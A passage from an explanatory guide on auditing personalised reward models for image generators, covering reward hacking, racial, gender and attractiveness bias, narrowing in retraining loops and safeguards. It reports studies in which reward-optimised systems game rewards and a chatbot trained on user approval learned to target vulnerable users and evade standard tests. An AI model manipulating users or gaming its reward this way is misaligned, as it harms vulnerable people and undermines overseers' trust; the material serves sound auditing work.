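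4. Measure diversity. For each prompt, compute 1 minus the similarity of every pair of images, then average. Passaro and colleagues do this with DreamSim, a measure trained to match human judgements of visual similarity. Some narrowing is the purpose of personalisation, so also check which kind of variety is falling. Chen, Hu and colleagues test identity, style, layout and tone separately, with 800 prompts for each. A love of watercolour should reduce variety in style, but it is no reason for every face to look the same.

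5. Check prompt fidelity. List the facts that each prompt specifies, such as four cats or a red car, and count how many appear. Some faults, such as garbled text, are visible in a single image. Others, such as a drift towards photorealism, are easier to detect by comparing the image with the original generator's image for the same prompt, as *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* recommends.

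6. Ask the user. At three or more stages, show 20 pairs that each contain a steered image and its baseline, in random order and without labels. If the user had no preference, they would choose the baseline 15 or more times only about 2% of the time, so a result like that is a good reason to stop. Smaller declines will show up only when the developer pools results from many users.

7. Fix a stopping rule before starting. For example, stop if the steering reward has risen but the independent reward has fallen by more than it normally varies between batches of baseline images. Also stop if prompt fidelity drops, if diversity falls by more than a quarter in a respect unrelated to the user's taste, or if users prefer the baseline. Then return to the last stage that passed every check. In the CLIP experiment, with HPS as the independent reward, a rule that ignored changes below 0.1% would have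 returned to step 200 and kept nearly half of the rise in CLIP.

Developers should keep the checks out of the training reward. If a developer adds the independent reward to the objective because it detected a problem, the generator can learn to exploit that reward too, and the developer then needs a new independent reward for monitoring.

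## Checking for biased tastes

A reward model can pass every check for hacking and still score images of some people higher than images of others. Those scores may even correctly predict what its annotators or its user would choose. Personalised models often build on population rewards or on the same data. PAT, for example, was trained on Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore. A developer should therefore measure the population reward's biases before measuring what personalisation adds.

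### Who appears after optimisation

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how steering a generator with a reward affects the people in its images. Like PAT, it optimised the starting noise, adjusting it 100 times per image. It used three generators that make an image in a single step.

In one experiment, the prompts specified a person's sex and sometimes their race and activity, as in a Black man riding a bike. A classifier checked the images for sexual content before and after optimisation. After optimisation with PickScore, the share of flagged images rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 points for male subjects, although none of the prompts were sexual. The proportion of bare skin also rose 2.3 times as much for female subjects as for male subjects.

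Another experiment used prompts that left race and sex open, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". Magid and colleagues searched for starting noise that gave, for example, a Black female doctor, then optimised that noise for a reward. When the reward was ImageReward or HPS v2, a second classifier labelled more than 80% of the originally Black subjects as White. Across all non-White subjects, the share that changed to White was 89.2% for HPS v2, 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. Subjects who started as White nearly always stayed White. Optimising for ImageReward also turned more than 39% of female subjects into male ones.

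The search had found unusual noise, so any change to it might have made the generator return to its default doctor, who is often White. Magid and colleagues also ran the optimisation in reverse, lowering the reward. Non-White subjects then kept their apparent race more often, and with HPS v2 and ImageReward more of the other subjects became Black. A simple return to the default would not depend on whether the reward was raised or lowered, so the rewards probably caused much of the shift.

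The exact percentages are less certain because they depend on automatic classifiers. The race classifier compares an image's CLIP features with averages from portraits of people who reported their own race and sex, then picks the closest group. It has no "unclear" option, and a change in lighting might alter the label. HPS v2 also builds on CLIP, so optimising for it could change those features more than the person's appearance. But ImageReward, which builds on a different model, BLIP, produced a similar shift. Magid and colleagues warn that classifiers for sexual content may flag some bodies more readily than others. Having people label a sample of the images would show how much these errors affect the percentages.

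The optimisation method limits the findings too. Choosing the best of a few images, or training a generator with a divergence penalty, could have a smaller effect than 100 noise adjustments. The default settings also gave the rewards very different weights, from 0.01 for CLIP to 5 for HPS v2, so the experiment can't reliably show which reward is the most biased.

Scoring existing images avoids some of these problems. Magid and colleagues scored sets of images that differed mainly in a person's apparent race or sex. HPS v2 and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". For prompts about jobs, the reward models tended to score male faces higher in occupations where most US workers are men, and female faces higher where most are women. These differences were smaller in a dataset whose images showed uniforms and workplaces,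 perhaps because those details also affected the scores.

A small difference in score can greatly change who appears in the images. Suppose a generator makes White and Black doctors equally often, and the reward is 0.4 points higher for White doctors. The earlier formula for the best steered generator gives 60% White doctors with a penalty weight of β = 1, and 98% with β = 0.1.

Bias can also change between versions of the same reward. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), a study of video generators, compared image rewards with a CLIP baseline. Adding HPS v2.0 moved the average gender-bias score by 0.68, a large effect, while HPS v2.1 and PickScore each moved it by less than 0.05. Developers should therefore repeat the audit when they update the population reward.

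### Attractive faces

Annotators can favour attractive people even when the instructions ask about image quality. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the images were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, participants tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive. This happened when the instructions asked for "image fidelity/quality", and more strongly when they asked for "aesthetic preference".

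Mannering and colleagues then used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard. Attractive generated faces led less attractive real ones by 124 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 points. However, the attractiveness gap was about 34 points out of 100 in the first case and 10 in the second. If Elo rises in proportion to this gap, attractiveness accounts for about 105 of the 124 Elo points, and the remaining 19 reflect some other advantage of the generated images.

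The 124 points come from a deliberately lopsided contest, so they don't measure the distortion in any real leaderboard. Participants also rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, which may have influenced their ratings.

Mannering and colleagues tested reward models by editing 100 face images, changing one of 40 attributes at a time. The table shows how strongly each model's score rose with the "attractive" edit. MPS is another population reward.

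| Reward model | Correlation with the "attractive" edit |
|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 | 0.68 |
| PickScore | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 |
| MPS | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 |

For every model except ImageReward, this was the strongest correlation among the 40 attributes. The edits may also have changed other things, such as make-up or sharpness. HPSv3 showed a smaller effect on unedited photographs, where editing faults can't be the cause. Its score there had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness, which would account for about 12% of the variation in scores.

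ImageReward's lower correlation may come from its instructions, which stressed fidelity and matching the prompt. If so, the wording of the question matters for personalised models too. Maerten and colleagues asked PAMELA's users about beauty and liking, which is closer to the "aesthetic preference" wording, so the ratings may contain more of this bias, though nobody appears to have checked.

The bias can override the prompt. Mannering and colleagues asked for "a photo of an unattractive face" and optimised the starting noise for HPS v2.1. With one generator, the average attractiveness score from a separate model rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller test with 300 portraits, 61 faces changed from male to female and three changed from female to male. Magid and colleagues found that ImageReward had the opposite effect on pictures of people at work, so an audit should cover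 several kinds of picture.

### Images that are meant to be ugly

Population rewards may also suppress styles that most people dislike. *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) argues that training every generator towards one standard of beauty takes control away from users. Artists have often made ugly or disturbing work on purpose, as the Dadaists did in response to the First World War, and a generator that makes every picture pleasant is a poor tool for that kind of art.

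Guo, Qian and colleagues had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary image captions to request qualities such as blur, gloom or clashing colours. They generated one image from each original caption and one from each rewritten version. They then checked whether reward models, given the rewritten prompt, scored the image that followed it higher than the more conventional one.

| Model | Chose the image that followed the prompt |
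|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| HPS v2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

BLIP and CLIP were trained to match images with text, not to predict preferences. Their high scores suggest that the prompts weren't too hard to understand, and that preference training caused the other models to overlook the prompt. An AI model judged which image followed each prompt, but its judgments agreed well with people's. The problem extends to emotions. In a poster by Guo, Qian and colleagues, HPSv3 scored a happy face higher 81% of the time when the prompt asked for an angry one.

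HPSv3 also gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while polished AI-generated images typically score between 10 and 15. This is weaker evidence, because a painting differs from most of the images that reward models learn from. Guo, Qian and colleagues respond that a low score, whatever its cause, discourages generators from producing such styles.

The main objection is that a default which pleases most people is sensible. That is a good defence for a prompt like "a cat", where the generator has to choose some style, but it doesn't justify ignoring a user who asks for a blurred, gloomy cat. Guo, Qian and colleagues therefore want users to be able to adjust aesthetic alignment or switch it off.

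A personalised reward helps when a prompt is vague, but it could make the picture worse when the prompt is explicit. Suppose Maya has always chosen serene landscapes and now asks for a bleak one to accompany a poem about grief. A reward fitted to her past choices may make the picture too serene, so a developer should also run the test by Guo, Qian and colleagues with users' personal rewards.

### Whether personalisation corrects a bias or deepens it

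Maerten and colleagues believe that population rewards reflect the taste of dominant groups of annotators. If they are right, personalisation could correct this bias. As evidence, they used PAMELA to steer images with profiles for different age ranges. The images for younger profiles had more saturated colours, which population rewards also tend to favour.

The only evidence for the age difference is example images. Maerten and colleagues don't report measuring saturation across many prompts or asking people of different ages to judge the results. Some age groups may also have had little influence on the model. PAMELA's training data included PARA, for which *AesBiasBench* (Li, Po and colleagues, 2025) lists only age groups between 18 and 40.

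The conclusion about population rewards goes beyond what these images show. The saturated colours could reflect younger annotators' tastes, or they could come from reward hacking. A developer who knows the annotators' ages could test this by training two otherwise identical population rewards, one on younger people's choices and one on older people's. If both produced equally saturated images, age would not be the explanation.

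The opposing worry is that a personalised model will learn a user's prejudice. No published study appears to have measured this in a personalised image reward, but the risk follows from how such models work. Suppose again that the population reward is 0.4 points higher for White doctors. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts a 60% chance that a user will choose the White doctor in a matched pair. If a user keeps choosing White doctors and the personal part of the reward adds another point, the prediction rises to 80%. The personal part can also cancel the 0.4 points for a user whose choices show no such preference.

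But correcting the bias requires evidence, and in PAT a user whose record contains no relevant pairs inherits the population's preference. Few users are likely to see many pairs that show the same scene with people of different races, so most will probably inherit that preference.

A model can also infer a prejudice from a coincidence. If 1,000 users with no racial preference each judged five pairs showing two people of different apparent race, about 31 of them would choose the lighter-skinned person all five times. As in the earlier saturation example, PAT's formula at γ = 0.5 would give each of those users a 76% chance of making the same choice again.

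Group profiles carry a different risk, because they can assign a taste to someone who has made no choices. Li and colleagues asked 19 general-purpose multimodal models to judge photographs, with and without details of a viewer's age, gender or education. Adding these details often increased stereotyping, especially in predictions of emotion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, predicted fear more often for women, younger people and people with less education.

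Real groups may differ, so a difference between groups isn't necessarily a stereotype. For this reason, Li and colleagues also compared the models' answers with ratings from real people. When no gender was stated, the models' predictions of emotion were closest to women's answers, but stating the gender moved them towards men's. Larger models generally matched people better and stereotyped less.

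These results apply most directly to systems that give a general-purpose model a written description of the user. PAMELA's predictor learned group differences from real ratings, so it may stereotype less.

Some users may also get worse predictions than others. Goree, Khoo and Crandall (2023), in *Correct for Whom?*, studied models that predict a person's taste in photographs from a few examples. The models predicted some people's preferences significantly better than others', and it was difficult to tell in advance whose they would predict well. A developer who compares accuracy only between men and women, or between age groups, could therefore miss the users whose tastes the model predicts badly.

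### Removing demographic directions from the reward

*Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* proposes removing demographic information before the reward model calculates a score. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier, finds a direction in the model's image features that separates, for example, images of men from images of women. The filter then removes the part of each image's features that lies along that direction:

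x′ = x − (x · d)d

Here x is the list of features, d is the demographic direction scaled to length 1, and x′ is the filtered list. Suppose there are two features, d is (0.6, 0.8), and the reward is the first feature plus half the second.

| Image | Features x | x · d | Filtered features x′ | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: male doctor | (2, 1) | 2.0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
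| B: female doctor, otherwise identical | (2.6, 1.8) | 3.0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| C: the doctor from A in softer light | (3, 1) | 2.6 | (1.44, −1.08) | 3.5 | 0.9 |

Before filtering, B scores one point higher than A only because of the doctor's sex. After filtering, they score the same. An unwanted side effect is that soft light's advantage falls from 1 point to 0.4, because soft light overlaps with the demographic direction in this example.

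In tests on Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 1.5, the filter restored most of the racial and gender diversity that preference training had removed. It also preserved prompt fidelity and image quality as measured by other rewards.

No published test appears to combine the filter with a user vector, but the formula partly shows whether the filter would still work. In a weighted-sum model, the personal reward would be λ_u · x′. Images A and B have the same x′, so they get the same score whatever the user's weights. The filter therefore works with personalisation if every part of the model receives only filtered features. It fails if, for example, a vision-language model that writes the user's profile receives the original images.

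A linear probe will rarely find every trace of race or sex. Hairstyle, make-up or clothing may still reveal either, and fitting a user's weights can amplify what remains. Suppose the filter removes 90% of a one-point difference. The table shows what PAT's formula predicts at γ = 0.5 for a user who has always chosen the man in such pairs.

| Consistent choices | Predicted chance without the filter | Predicted chance with the filter |
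|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76% | 51% |
| 50 | 94% | 56% |
| 500 | 99% | 76% |

The filter gives almost complete protection when a user's record is short, even if the record shows a preference by coincidence. It works less well when the record is long, because the model can then put a large weight on a small remaining clue. A developer should therefore repeat the probe on the fitted personal scores, especially for the most active users.

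Mannering and colleagues correct the final score instead. They use 1,000 images to learn how much to adjust a reward for predicted attractiveness. For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced HPSv3's correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. Applying the same adjustment to every user would remove the shared bias but leave any extra preference for attractiveness in a user's own weights. The result also depends on the attractiveness predictor, which has biases of its own.

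Both methods assume the preference is unwanted. Someone illustrating a family story may reasonably want characters who look like their relatives, and a filtered reward can't learn this from past choices. The user would have to ask for this in the prompt.

### An audit with matched images

The most direct check is to score images that differ only in a person's apparent race, gender or attractiveness, using the reward model before and after personalisation. The sample sizes below are practical guesses.

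1. Choose 100 scenes that include people at work, portraits and everyday activities. Make several versions of each by editing one attribute of the person. Have people reject any version in which the lighting, clothes or sharpness also changed. Magid and colleagues found stray differences, such as earrings and facial hair, even in datasets built for this purpose.

2. Add control pairs in which the edit replaces the person with someone of the same apparent race, gender and attractiveness. The score differences in these pairs show how much editing alone affects the reward.

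3. Score every image for at least 200 users with the user information removed, then with only a group profile, and then with each user's own record. Use neutral prompts as well as prompts that specify the person. A reward should be able to tell when an image doesn't match a request for a Black female doctor.

4. Calculate a gap for each user. Subtract the score of one version from the score of the other, average over the scenes, and divide by the standard deviation of that user's scores on ordinary images. If the gap typically varies by one unit between scenes, 100 scenes give a standard error of 0.1.

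5. Report the spread of the gaps as well as the average. Suppose the population reward has a gap of 0.4 for everyone. After personalisation, half the users have no gap and the other half have a gap of 0.8. The average is still 0.4, although the model has corrected the bias for some users and doubled it for others.

6. Fit each user's reward twice, using a different half of their record each time. If the two gaps are unrelated across users, the personal differences are probably noise. A stable gap could be a real preference, or a preference for something else that happens to go with race or gender in that user's record.

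7. With their consent, ask some users to choose between the matched images. If the model predicts that a group of users will choose the White doctor 80% of the time and they do so 50% of the time, the model has invented the prejudice. People may hide a preference when they can guess the purpose of the test, so mix these pairs with ordinary ones.

8. Generate images from prompts that leave the person's identity open, with and without the personal reward, from the same starting noise. Have people label who appears, with "unclear" as an option, and record any sexualised content. Repeat this at the steering strength that real users will get, because a gap too small to notice in the scores can still remove a group from the images.

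## Preventing narrowing and manipulation over time

The checks so far treat a user's taste as fixed and test the system at one moment. In regular use, the user chooses between images the generator made, and those choices train the next version of the system. This loop can fail in three ways. The system's estimate of the user's taste can stay the same after the taste changes, the range of images it offers can shrink even though the taste hasn't changed, or the system can earn more reward by changing what the user wants.

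### How a mild preference takes over

Suppose a generator makes misty and clear landscapes equally often, and Maya slightly prefers mist. When shown one of each, she picks the misty one 60% of the time, so the odds that she picks mist are 1.5 to 1. The developer retunes the generator on the images she picks, then repeats the process with the new generator. If she chooses from many images each time, every round multiplies the odds of a misty image by 1.5.

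| Rounds of retuning | Odds of mist | Misty share, many images per choice | Misty share, two images per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 55% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 69% | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 77% | 65% |
| 10 | 58 | 98% | 89% |

Maya's taste has not changed. After ten rounds, she would still pick a clear landscape four times out of ten, but she hardly ever sees one.

The constant factor comes from *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024). The paper shows that when users choose among many candidates, each round multiplies an image's probability by e^r, where r is its reward, and then rescales the total to 100%. A reward lead of 0.405 therefore multiplies the odds by e^0.405, or about 1.5. Narrowing is slower when users choose between two images because often both are misty or both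 are clear, so the choice doesn't favour either kind.

Ferbach and colleagues also show that t rounds of this kind have the same effect as one steering run with a penalty weight of β = 1/t. Ten cautious updates therefore move the generator as far as a single run at β = 0.1, which a careful developer might have rejected.

The preference compounds only because each round starts from the previous generator. If the developer instead returned to the original generator each time and steered it with Maya's reward at β = 1, the misty share would stay at 60%. The Bradley-Terry model also helps, because it compares only images that appeared together, so showing more misty images doesn't in itself raise the score for mist. Counting saved images lacks this protection, because once 98% of the images are misty, nearly everything Maya saves will be misty too.

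Narrowing also makes the estimate of Maya's taste hard to correct. When 98% of the landscapes are misty, only about 3% of random pairs contain one misty and one clear landscape. If Maya stopped liking mist and then judged 20 pairs, there would be about an even chance that none of them offered a choice between misty and clear.

### Generators retrained on their users' choices

Ferbach and colleagues proved that a generator retrained only on chosen images ends up making only the highest-scoring images it could make at the start. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as aeroplanes and cats. In each round, the generator made 50,000 images and a simulated user kept 2,500, favouring aeroplanes. Aeroplanes came to dominate the output within ten rounds. In another run, the simulated user favoured images that a classifier labelled confidently. The mix of classes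 in the output still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

Adding real photographs prevented this. When they made up two thirds of each round's training data, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

Whether differences between a service's many users prevent a collapse depends on how the theory models those differences. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, treat them as noise around a shared score. The loop then still settles on the images with the highest average appeal, and a small change in the scores can completely change which images those are. They prove that the outcome is stable if the share of fixed reference data exceeds (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of images per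 choice. With four images, the share must exceed 75% for this guarantee, although a smaller share may be enough in practice.

In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) instead give groups of users different favourites. Their CIFAR-10 experiment used no fresh data. The last column converts entropy, their measure of variety, into an equivalent number of equally common classes.

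| Simulated preferences | Entropy | Equivalent classes |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.032 | 1.0 |
| Two, split 30:70 | 0.036 | 1.0 |
| Two, split 40:60 | 0.791 | 2.2 |
| Two, split 50:50 | 1.098 | 3.0 |
| Five, equal | 1.687 | 5.4 |

The theory predicts that when two tastes are far apart, each keeps roughly its share of the choices. Balanced disagreement did preserve variety, but a 30% minority lost almost all of its share, so developers shouldn't rely on this prediction to protect minority tastes. If a generator learns from one user alone, other people's tastes can't help preserve variety. This is the single-preference case, unless the user has several distinct tastes.

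*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user whose taste changes as well. After each round, this taste moves slightly towards the generator's current average image. When the taste initially favoured aeroplanes, their share rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When it initially favoured cats, cats became dominant instead.

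This doesn't show that changing tastes caused the collapse. The simulated taste was entirely for aeroplanes or cats at the start and moved only 1% of the way towards the generator's output in each round. Varying that speed didn't change the overall pattern. The collapse mainly repeats what Ferbach and colleagues found with a fixed taste. The new theoretical result is that, with enough reference data, the final state is the same whatever the starting taste. In the experiment, a 90% share of real images kept the classes close to equal for all 20 rounds.

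### When changing the user pays

A system that optimises its reward over many sessions may also change the user's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) argues that most training methods wrongly assume preferences are fixed. In its framework, each action can change the person as well as the world, and how the person rates the results depends on their state at the time. The developer therefore has to decide which version of the person should do the rating.

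Suppose a generator makes excellent glossy portraits but only decent landscapes. Maya rates each session of landscapes 6. She rates her first two sessions of portraits 3 each, then gets used to them and rates every later one 8. The table gives the total for ten sessions of each.

| Whose ratings count | Landscapes | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Maya at the time of each session | 60 | 70 |
| Maya as she was at the start | 60 | 30 |
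| Maya as she is at the end | 60 | 80 |

If the developer adds up the user's ratings as they come in, the best strategy is to shift her taste towards portraits, because portraits are easier for this generator to do well. This is true even though the objective doesn't explicitly reward influence. If the developer counts only ratings given at the end, this strategy does even better, because those ratings don't include the two sessions she disliked.

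Using Maya's initial taste removes this incentive but can cause what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. Suppose Maya visits an exhibition and comes to love portraits. A reward model frozen before the visit keeps scoring landscapes higher, and a system that optimises it over many sessions might steer her back to her old taste. Refitting the model doesn't always help, because someone the system has already influenced may sincerely ask for more of the same.

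Planning over a shorter period removes some incentives to manipulate users. In the example, portraits come out ahead only after more than five sessions, so a system that optimises one image at a time gains nothing by switching to them. PAT, PPD and PAMELA's prompt search all optimise one image at a time, and the risk would grow if a developer trained them to maximise approval or subscriptions over months. But short planning can also miss later harms. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, and only a system that looks further ahead takes that loss into account.

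Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found serious flaws in all of them. Some reward unwanted influence, and others are so restrictive that the system is often only allowed to do nothing. The numbers also can't be used to tell whether a change is manipulation. In the portrait example, they would be the same if the system had instead helped Maya learn to appreciate abstract paintings, as a good art teacher would.

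An earlier simulation shows how large the effect could be in a recommender system. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose tastes could drift towards whatever they expected to see. The table gives total engagement over a session, judged by the users' tastes at the time and by their original tastes.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes |
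|---|---|---|
| Optimises the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Optimises the long run | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Optimises the long run, with a penalty for drift | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement by shifting users' tastes so that their choices were more predictable. Judged by their original tastes, the content they ended up with had no value. Penalising drift fixed this but reduced engagement by 30%. The researchers designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, so it shows that the incentive can matter but doesn't show that it does on real platforms. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulation occurs in practice.

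The closest experiment on generative models uses text. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained chatbots on approval from simulated users, some of whom approved when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background details, encouraged their habits, and behaved well with everyone else. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the manipulation didn't require long-term planning. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often missed the problem, and filtering the training data with an AI judge sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

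A personalised image generator gets the same kind of cue from its description of each user. For example, it could learn that a few insecure users approve of portraits that make them look thinner, and make such portraits only for them. No published study appears to have tested for this. If it happened, it would not show up in an average over all users.

### Whether tailored images persuade better

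Manipulation would be a more immediate danger if personalised images could easily change their viewers' minds. In *PVP* (2025), a dataset of persuasive images, viewers' psychological characteristics significantly affected how persuasive they rated an image, but the dataset doesn't record whether anyone changed their behaviour.

An older marketing study described by YouGov found that viewers had better attitudes towards brands and a greater intention to buy when pictures matched their personalities. The study tested choosing a suitable picture, which is easier than generating one. In an experiment covered by PsyPost, people reported slightly stronger emotions when an AI-generated picture suited their cultural background. Those pictures were tailored to groups, and a stronger emotion doesn't show that someone's opinion has changed.

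In a series of experiments on AI-generated advertisements, summarised by the advertising research organisation ARF, moderate personalisation improved attitudes, but excessive personalisation made people uncomfortable and worried about manipulation and privacy.

Experiments with text are larger, and their results are mixed. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, samples of 440 and 804 people found real political advertisements more persuasive when the text suited their level of the personality trait openness to experience. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* found that messages ChatGPT wrote for particular personalities generally beat generic ones. In one experiment, the researchers already knew the personalities of 297 people, and ChatGPT wrote each of them advertisements for a trip to Rome and a pair of trainers.

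Other studies found little or no benefit from tailoring. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* gave GPT-4 personal details about each participant and, to maximise the effect, told it to conceal both the targeting and the fact that it was an AI. The messages changed opinions, but tailored messages were no more persuasive overall than untailored ones. PsyPost (2026) describes two preregistered experiments by Lisa Argyle and colleagues in which neither tailoring nor a conversation with the AI added much to the effect of a single generic argument.

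The findings probably differ because the positive studies mostly measured how persuasive people found a message, while those with null results measured changes in opinion. None of these studies measured how much more a personalised AI image changes a person's behaviour than a generic one does. The text results suggest that the benefit of personalisation could be small, but they don't rule out a slow change in taste from thousands of images, because each experiment tested only brief exposure.

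### Evidence against a strong narrowing effect

Studies of real recommender systems give reasons to doubt the worst predictions. *Exploring the Filter Bubble* (Nguyen, Hui and colleagues, 2014) found that the films recommended to users of the film site MovieLens became slightly less varied over time, but users who followed the recommendations experienced less narrowing than those who didn't. *Like-minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reported that cutting posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users had no measurable effect on their political attitudes.

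A narrower range of consumption is easier to detect than a change in attitude. In a Spotify experiment, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (*The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, 2020) found that personalised podcast recommendations increased listening by 29% but reduced the variety of each person's listening by about 12%. So personalisation can narrow what people consume without necessarily changing what they think or like.

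These findings carry over only partly. Other people keep adding to a recommender's catalogue, whereas a generator can make misty landscapes indefinitely. But its user can ask for a desert at noon at any time, which gives them more control than a feed does. That control is weaker in systems that need no prompt. *Recommendations Beyond Catalogs* (Patron, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator, REBECA, that can work entirely from a user's past ratings. Stronger guidance makes its images fit the user's signal better but reduces their variety.

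Some users want a narrow range of images. An illustrator needs the same style on all 30 pages of a children's book, and a company may want every picture to match its brand. Adding variety would make the tool worse for these users. It should instead be judged by whether they can easily leave the style when the project ends.

### Safeguards and their costs

No published study appears to have tested the following safeguards on real users of a personalised image generator. The calculations use invented numbers to show the trade-offs.

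The simplest protection is to restart from the original generator at every update, which stops mild preferences from compounding. This takes more computation because the developer has to repeat the whole tuning run each time instead of adding to the last one.

Reserved exploration means choosing some images without regard to the user's estimated taste. In Maya's case, the developer could mix images from the original generator, half of which are misty, into each round's training data. The formula from Ferbach and colleagues then gives the long-run share of misty landscapes.

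| Original images in each round | Long-run misty share |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 87% |
| 20% | 76% |
| 50% | 59% |

Reserving even 10% of the places for exploratory images prevents a complete collapse, but about half must be reserved to bring the share of misty images down to 60%, the rate at which Maya would choose mist. Showing her the reserved images, as well as training on them, also lets her reveal a change of taste, but it means she sees more images she doesn't want. If she likes exploratory images half as often as personalised ones, reserving 20% of the places reduces the number she likes by 10%.

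Exploration costs less when it targets the classes that are disappearing. Wei and colleagues wanted to keep each of four rare classes, which they treated as more expensive to collect, above 8% of the output. Reference data spread evenly over all ten classes met the target when it made up 80% of the training data, but not at 50%. Data concentrated on the right classes met it at 33%, for about two thirds of the cost of the 80% version. In a service with many users, reference data also limits the damage from people who choose dishonestly, although *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a small amount of real data wasn't enough to stop a deliberate attack.

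Fading old choices helps the model adjust when a user's taste changes. For example, the developer could halve the weight of each choice every six months. A user who makes ten choices a month would then have a record worth about 87 recent choices, however long they had used the service. Halving the weight every month would leave only about 14, few enough for the model to start learning noise again. Fading can also make narrowing worse. Maya's oldest choices came from a varied set of images. If they fade while her recent choices are all between misty landscapes, the model loses its best evidence that she sometimes likes clear ones. Developers should therefore combine fading with exploration.

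The system could also ask for considered judgements instead of counting clicks. *Personalized Generation In Large Model Era* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists searches, clicks, likes, views and purchases among the behaviour that personalised generators learn from, and most of these record a moment's attention. Once a month, a developer could show a user 20 images, some from their recent results and some from outside their usual range, and ask which kinds they want to see more often. As with written comments, this takes effort and favours patient users. The user's answers may also reflect any influence that has already taken place, so the developer could keep the answers from the first month for comparison.

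A control group separates the effect of personalisation from changes in taste that would happen anyway with age, fashion and the seasons. Carroll and colleagues estimated this natural drift in their 2022 simulation by giving users random recommendations. The developer of an image service could randomly assign some users to the unpersonalised generator and regularly ask everyone to judge the same fixed set of image pairs. If the share of misty images chosen rose from 60% in both groups to 75% with personalisation and 65% without it, personalisation would account for 10 of the 15 percentage points.

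With 500 people in each group and 20 pairs per person, such a comparison could reliably detect a difference of about four points, if individual results vary by about 23 points. The control users lose the benefits of personalisation while they take part, and the unpersonalised generator has a default style that may influence them too. Drifts in opposite directions can cancel out in the average, so the developer should measure how far each person has moved from where they started.

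A difference between the groups doesn't prove harm, because some users will have discovered a style they love. The developer could show people examples of what they chose a year ago and what they choose now, and ask whether they are happy with the change. If many users with personalised models say they miss what they used to get, the developer should weaken the steering and increase exploration, even if the approval ratings those users give have gone up.

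## Setting limits on what personalisation may change

Weakening the steering reduces the influence of a user's taste on every part of an image. A developer can also decide in advance which properties that taste may change. The system can reasonably use Maya's liking for mist to set the weather in her landscapes. It's harder to justify using a user's past choices to determine whether a surgeon is a man, or how much clothing a woman wears, because the results affect other people.

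### Who should set the limits

One approach is a shared floor, which blocks some content for everyone and leaves the rest to the user. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) is the main statement of this approach. It is about language models, but most of the reasoning carries over to images. It proposes three tiers, the first of which is the law, which rules out severe harms such as child abuse material. The organisation that runs the model then adds its own limits, and users may personalise whatever remains. No tier can override the one above it, so a user's settings can't unlock what the organisation blocks. The best argument for this approach is that it lets people make choices that mostly affect themselves, but not ones that could seriously harm others. Its weak point is the middle tier, because organisations may set their limits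 for commercial reasons and users have little say.

A second approach lets each user set every threshold. The argument for it is that a few developers and annotators now make decisions for hundreds of millions of people with very different values, which Kirk and colleagues call the "tyranny of the crowdworker". A medical teacher needs accurate anatomy that a general filter might flag as explicit, while a parent wants a much stricter filter for a child, and no single threshold suits both. But this argument only applies to images that affect nobody except the viewer. If a user asks for a degrading picture of a classmate, the picture can harm the classmate regardless of what the user is willing to see.

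Uniform rules apply the same limits to everyone, so they need no information about users that could leak or be wrong. They are also much easier to test. Checking one set of limits on 1,000 prompts takes 1,000 images, while checking 1,000 users' thresholds on the same prompts takes a million. However, uniform rules block legitimate work by people like the medical teacher.

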